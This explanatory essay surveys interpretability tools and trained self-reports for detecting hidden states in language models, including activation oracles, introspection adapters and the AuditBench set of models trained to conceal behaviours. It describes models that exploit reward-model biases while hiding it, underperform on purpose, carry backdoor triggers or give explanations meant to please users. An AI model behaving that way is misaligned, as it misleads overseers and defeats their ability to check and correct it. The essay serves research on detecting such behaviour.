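If the state occurred in only 0.5% of transcripts, about 8% of the same tool's flags would be correct. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% in the original example would raise the share of correct flags to 83%.

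Researchers often can't estimate *f* precisely enough for this calculation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' measure of evaluation awareness flagged 2 of 50 ordinary transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Both were conversations about designing evaluations. Two flags in 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. In the example above, rates in that range would make between 25% and 90% of the flags correct.

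A second tool can help if its errors are independent of the first tool's. If both tools have the original error rates, about 95% of the transcripts that both flag would really have the state, but requiring both to flag a transcript would miss 19% of the cases instead of 10%. But two decoders that guess from the same text will tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence.

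### What the tools miss

The table can include the five missed transcripts only because the example assumes their number. In a real audit, nobody knows how many hidden states the tools have missed, so researchers usually have to estimate coverage, the share of relevant states that a tool detects, from models with planted facts.

Reading only one layer or a sample of tokens explains some misses, but not all. On the blackmail test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that even tokens right next to Claude's written suspicion had descriptions that didn't mention it. They also suggest that some information might be impossible to put into words. A model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular input, may be unable to name the trigger even when other tools can detect it. An NLA that starts as a copy of that model might have the same limitation.

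A decoder can also learn not to report something it represents. For models trained only to give hints about their secrets, Bersia and Gaintseva found that training an oracle on a model's activations made it worse at reading that model's secret, the opposite of what they expected. An ordinary oracle recovered the exact word in 94% of cases, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with other secrets and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret. Probes could still find the word inside the oracle that failed to name it. Decoders derived from a model don't always have this problem, since the NLA that revealed a model's reward-seeking motive started as a copy of that model.

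Other apparent misses come from where the researcher sets the threshold for a "Yes". Oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "No" by default. On one test for flattery in a chain of thought, an oracle's answers were right only 50% of the time. But it gave "Yes" a higher score for a random flattering case than for a random ordinary one 83% of the time. Lowering the threshold would recover many of the missed cases but also cause more false alarms.

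Greater precision can reduce coverage. *Building Better Activation Oracles* tested a filter that keeps an oracle's answer about a secret word only if at least eight of ten replies agree. The filter raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but kept only 19.4% of the answers. In 1,000 cases, the unfiltered oracle would give 466 correct answers, and the filter would keep about 183 of them. The filter suits an investigator who needs a few reliable leads, but not one who wants to show that a model has no secrets. Agreement can also mislead, because an oracle may make the same plausible guess every time.

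### Interventions that change the mechanism

Researchers usually test whether a model uses a state by altering that state, but the alteration may change how the model works. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Schrödinger's CoT*, using GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as it added three-digit numbers in writing. For example, if the model had written "111 + 400 = 511", they changed the next line to begin "611 + 30" and checked whether the model continued with 641 or the original 541.

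The model followed the altered number 39% of the time on average across five kinds of steps, and only about half the time even when it just had to copy the final sum. It may have relied on the original number until someone changed it, so these low rates may not mean that the written steps often fail to determine the answer. When the researchers let the model keep writing, it pointed out and corrected the error in 44 of 60 examples they checked by hand.

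Two further experiments support this explanation for one of the addition steps. When the researchers altered the number's representation in layers 5 to 19, the model's answer mostly changed to match, but altering it in earlier or later layers mostly left the original answer in place. The researchers suggest that the early layers detect an inconsistency, giving the model time to work around it. When they forced the model to use attention patterns recorded from undisturbed runs, it relied more on the altered number, as they had predicted.

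Intervening on a model can change the computation being studied, a problem that doesn't affect tools that only copy activations. It matters most when an intervention has no effect, since the model may have switched to another route to the answer. A specific, predicted change in the answer is stronger evidence, although an artificial state could also activate a route that the model wouldn't normally use. Researchers can reduce both risks by taking replacement values from real runs, intervening at several layers, and comparing the results with ordinary changes to the prompt. Freezing attention helps reveal a workaround, but it is also an intervention and prevents the model from adjusting its attention as it normally would.

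## Whether models can be trained to explain their own computation

Developers had not trained most of the models in these experiments to describe their own activations, and ordinary training rarely checks whether a model describes its computation accurately. When such a model cannot report something, the cause could be a fixed limit or a lack of training.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found a case where a model's activations contained information long before the model could report it. They took copies of OLMo 3 32B from different stages of training and altered the activations at one of nine sentences. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, a linear probe identified the altered sentence in 98.3% of trials, while the model's own answers were right in 11.1%, which is chance. In the finished base model, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%,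 although nobody had trained it to report alterations.

Further training can therefore fix a failure to report, but the information in this case was unusually easy to find. The injected vector was four times as long as a typical activation, and a probe was right 37.2% of the time even in a network with random weights. Injecting the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0 reduced the finished model's accuracy to 37.7%.

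### Learning from interpretability tools

A more direct approach is to train a model on correct descriptions of its computation. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained models to answer three kinds of question about a target model, and used existing interpretability methods to get the correct answers.

Some questions were about what a direction in the target's activations responds to. The directions came from sparse autoencoders, and the answers were automatically generated labels from Neuronpedia, a public site. For a direction that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the answer might be "city names".

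Others asked what would happen if an activation from one prompt replaced the matching activation in another. For example, would putting an activation from "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of" change the target model's completion from "France" to "Italy"? The researchers found the answers by running each swap.

The remaining questions were about hints. The target received a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "The answer is B", and the explainer had to say whether and how the target's answer would change without the hint. The researchers determined the correct explanation by giving the target the same question without the hint.

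Each explainer was a fine-tuned copy of the target or of another model, and the target itself stayed fixed. Training minimised the average of

−log *p*(*E* | *q*)

where *q* is the question, *E* is the answer from the interpretability method, and *p* is the probability that the explainer gives to that answer. For questions about directions and swaps, the software put the relevant vector into the explainer's prompt in place of a token's embedding. The questions about hints contained only text.

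In the table, the scores for directions are a language model's ratings, out of 100, of how closely each description matched the label. The other scores are percentages of answers that were exactly right.

| Question about | Target | Trained copy of the target | Another trained model | Untrained copy of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) | 40.1 |
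| Swaps | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 5.0% |
| Swaps | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 41.7% (Qwen3-8B) | 3.2% |
| Hints | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 8.9% |
| Hints | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 56.7% (Qwen3-8B) | 8.1% |

A larger explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, did not do better. It scored 63.9 on the 8B model's directions, or 74.1 after the researchers trained a matrix to convert the 8B model's vectors into the 70B model's format.

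The hint results are the clearest evidence that Qwen was poor at predicting its own behavior before training. Hints changed its answer in two-thirds of test cases, but the untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own answers to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model had to give the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the correct reply is "u". The models had to reply without writing out any intermediate steps.

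After training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior with 48.5% accuracy on new sets of prompts. GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted Llama's behavior with 31.8% accuracy. In the reverse comparison, GPT-4o predicted its own behavior with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. A difference in general ability can't explain why each model predicted itself better than the other model did.

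The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training it further in self-prediction. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it was not just repeating memorised facts about itself.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models internally simulate their own response and then work out the property they were asked to predict. This would explain why they failed to predict properties of long responses, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, since a single forward pass can't produce a whole review. The models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would change their own answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

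Self-prediction has little practical use, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, because anyone can run the prompt and see the response. It also doesn't show whether a model could say how it reaches its answers.

### Reporting learned preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (*Self-Interpretability*, 2025) tested whether models could report what their decisions depend on. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters, each with random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes. Suppose Macbeth is buying a flat and gives natural light a weight of 80 and ceiling height a weight of −60. On scales from 0 to 1, flat A scores 0.9 for light and 0.5 for height, and flat B scores 0.5 and 0.1. A's weighted total is 72 − 30 = 42 and B's is 40 − 6 = 34, so Macbeth chooses A.

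The training examples showed only the choices. When the researchers asked for the weights in separate conversations, the models' reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that their choices implied. Reports from the original models, which had not learned these preferences, correlated at 0.10 and −0.01. The researchers then trained the fine-tuned models on the correct weights for half the characters, which raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75.

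This training also improved reports about new characters, for whom the models relied on their existing ideas of what each would prefer. In GPT-4o, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71. That result is harder to interpret, because common sense could guide both the choices and the reports. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect, since learning to make the choices may also have taught the models to state the matching weights. Singh and colleagues likewise note that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring the decision as it happens.

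Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for evidence inside the network. They trained Qwen3-32B on the choices alone. After 1,000 steps, its choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights it was using. By 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, even though the model had not been trained on reports.

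Over the same period, the learned preferences moved five or six layers earlier in the network. The researchers suspect that this allowed an existing reporting mechanism to use them. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a 14-billion-parameter model. It reported its preferences markedly better than when they trained all 40 layers, which produced a model that chose well but reported badly.

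They also built 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported, and estimated how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. Both tasks depended most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters. In the inaccurate ones, reporting still depended most on layer 38, but choosing depended most on layer 49, which is too late for a reporting mechanism at layer 38 to use.

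This is good evidence that an accurate report can depend on the same weights as the decision, at least for simple preferences. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so a low score for one model doesn't show that its reports are false.

### Reporting habits and weight changes

Fine-tuning can also give a model habits that its developers don't know about. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) expresses a fine-tuned model's parameters as

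*θ*ᵢ = *θ*₀ + *τ*ᵢ

where *θ*₀ is the original model and *τ*ᵢ is the change made by fine-tuning. Researchers train an introspection adapter, a small set of add-on weights, to make any model fine-tuned from *θ*₀ describe the behaviour that its own *τ*ᵢ produces.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, built nearly 600 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with known habits, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or introducing errors only when asked to fix spelling. They trained a single adapter to make each version describe its own habit, then trained it further to favour accurate descriptions over invented ones.

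They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess to them. An investigator agent with the adapter identified the behaviour in 59% of attempts, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads activations. The scoring was generous because the agent could make ten guesses about each model.

The adapter was better at revealing what a model does than why. One model had learned to exploit a reward model's biases and to hide that it was doing so. With the adapter, it reported 16 of 52 biases, up from 2 without it, but it never reported trying to get high scores from the reward model. A natural language autoencoder sometimes helped agents find that motive in a similar model.

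Without an adapter, Qwen3 models of every size tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, described their habits less than 10% of the time. With an adapter, the rate rose from 37.7% in the smallest model to 77.3% in the largest.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) found that introspection adapters missed some of the seven behaviours tested and consistently reported wrong ones instead. The paper's own adapter detected all seven and roughly halved the rate of invented reports, but it requires the data used to fine-tune the model.

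### Self-knowledge or a shared format

A trained copy of a model may explain the original better than a different model does simply because the copy and the original use the same internal format. If a vector represents the same thing in both, the copy has less to learn.

Li and colleagues' results on directions support this explanation. Llama 3 8B, a separate model with activations very similar to those of Llama 3.1 8B, described the newer model's directions as well as the newer model's own copy did (77.0 and 76.2). The chat version of Gemma 2 9B described the base version's directions much better than the base version's copy did (57.1 and 43.5). The conversion matrix that helped Llama 3.1 70B is further evidence that format matters.

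*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) similarly argues that in self-prediction tests, a model may predict itself better than another model can because the two are inherently different. Binder and colleagues tested their models in both directions, but this doesn't answer the objection, because any model resembles itself more than it resembles another. Comparing a model with a nearly identical one would be a better test.

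A shared format for vectors doesn't explain all of Li and colleagues' results. Qwen had its largest advantage on the hint questions, which contained no vectors. On swaps, a copy of Qwen trained without the vector scored 59.9%, higher than Llama's 54.1% with it. Most of that advantage probably comes from the copy's weights, which let it work out what Qwen would answer, a process closer to self-simulation than to inspecting an activation.

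For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether this counts as introspection, because training a copy of the target reduces the labelling needed either way. With less than 1% of the labelled directions, Llama's copy reached 71% of its final score, while Qwen reached 35% of its own lower final score. The distinction matters more to someone who wants to trust what a model says about itself in ordinary conversation, because a copy could learn to describe vectors accurately and still invent reasons when a user asks why it gave an answer.

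### Whether labels limit reports

A model trained to explain itself using an interpretability tool's answers could become more accurate than the tool, because it can learn a general pattern from labels that are sometimes wrong. Suppose 100 features all respond to contrasts, and the tool labels 70 correctly and gives the other 30 wrong labels that have nothing in common. A model that learns the pattern could describe all 100 correctly. If the tool instead makes the same mistake about every feature of some recognisable kind, the model will probably learn the mistake.

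Li and colleagues found some improvement of this sort. One feature responded to phrases such as "rather than" but was labeled as responding to technical terms about computation. The trained explainer correctly described it as responding to comparisons and contrasts. They also had another model predict each feature's activity from its description. Predictions from the explainer's descriptions had an average correlation of 0.451 with the real activity, compared with 0.433 for the original labels. The difference is small, and the predicting model may share some of the errors in the Neuronpedia labels it was trained on.

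The labels for swaps and hints came from experiments on the target itself, so they don't have this problem. A trained report can't be more accurate than those experiments, but it can be quicker.

Shenoy and colleagues' results are stronger evidence against the supposed limit. They labelled each model based on the habits they had trained into it, rather than by reading its activations. Their adapter also worked on models with different behaviours and training, and it outperformed the tools that read activations.

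In all these cases, the researchers could check the reports because they already knew the right answers or could find them by experiment. Without such a check, nobody can tell whether a report is a correct generalisation or an invention like those Kutsyk and Zieliński found. Existing tools therefore limit how far people can trust trained reports more than they limit the reports' accuracy.

### States with no path to the report

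Training can't give a model access to information that the software never passes on, such as its final probabilities for "8" and "eight", but it can change what future runs pass on. Atkinson and colleagues made reports more accurate by forcing a model to store its preferences in earlier layers. Training might similarly lead a model to choose between "8" and "eight" a few layers sooner, so that the choice could be used when processing later tokens. The model would then be reporting a computation that the training had altered.

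A model can also learn to estimate a state it can no longer access by recomputing it. In one of Binder and colleagues' tests, training reduced Llama's average error in predicting the probabilities of its own answers from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. A model might therefore learn to report that "8" and "eight" had similar probabilities, even though it could not read the original values.

Li and colleagues provided the missing path themselves by copying vectors into the explainer's prompt. The same method could supply a vector from the last layer. But the explainer would then work as an outside tool, much like an Activation Oracle, and someone would need access to the weights to obtain the vector.

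The preferences and habits in the other studies are stored in the weights, so they are available on every forward pass. A model's ability to report them doesn't show that it could report what happened during one particular pass, such as the separate paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One test, which none of these studies ran, would be to train a model on descriptions taken from attribution graphs of many sums, then change one of the paths and check whether the model's report changes too.

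### Reports without access to the weights

Barez and colleagues point out that anyone who can chat with a model can ask it to explain itself. Probes and attribution graphs, however, require access to the model's activations. Trained self-explanation could therefore help users of closed models if the developer builds it into the product. An introspection adapter doesn't have this advantage by itself, because only someone with the model's weights can attach it.

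However, training can also teach a model to withhold or distort its reports. Two of the AuditBench models never disclosed their hidden behaviour when asked directly. With an adapter, they described it in 22% and 26% of replies, so training can partly undo concealment. Further training could presumably suppress the reports again. Barez and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for pleasing users may give the explanations it predicts they will like.

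Even a model's report of a problem can be weak evidence. Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to two models trained to hide their abilities by underperforming on purpose. These models claimed to do this or something similar in 33.0% of replies, but other misaligned models without such behavior made the same kind of claim in 15.8%. If one model in ten underperformed on purpose, a single such claim would raise the probability that the model making it does so from 10% to only about 19%. A denial is also weak evidence, and Barez and colleagues conclude that self-reports cannot establish that a model has no hidden objectives.

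Li and colleagues say that people must always check self-reports with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. Atkinson and colleagues' comparison of choosing and reporting is one such check. It works even if nobody understands the report, but it requires access to the model's weights. Someone who can only chat with the model can change the prompt and see whether the behaviour fits the explanation, but must rely on the developer or an outside auditor to check the computation itself.
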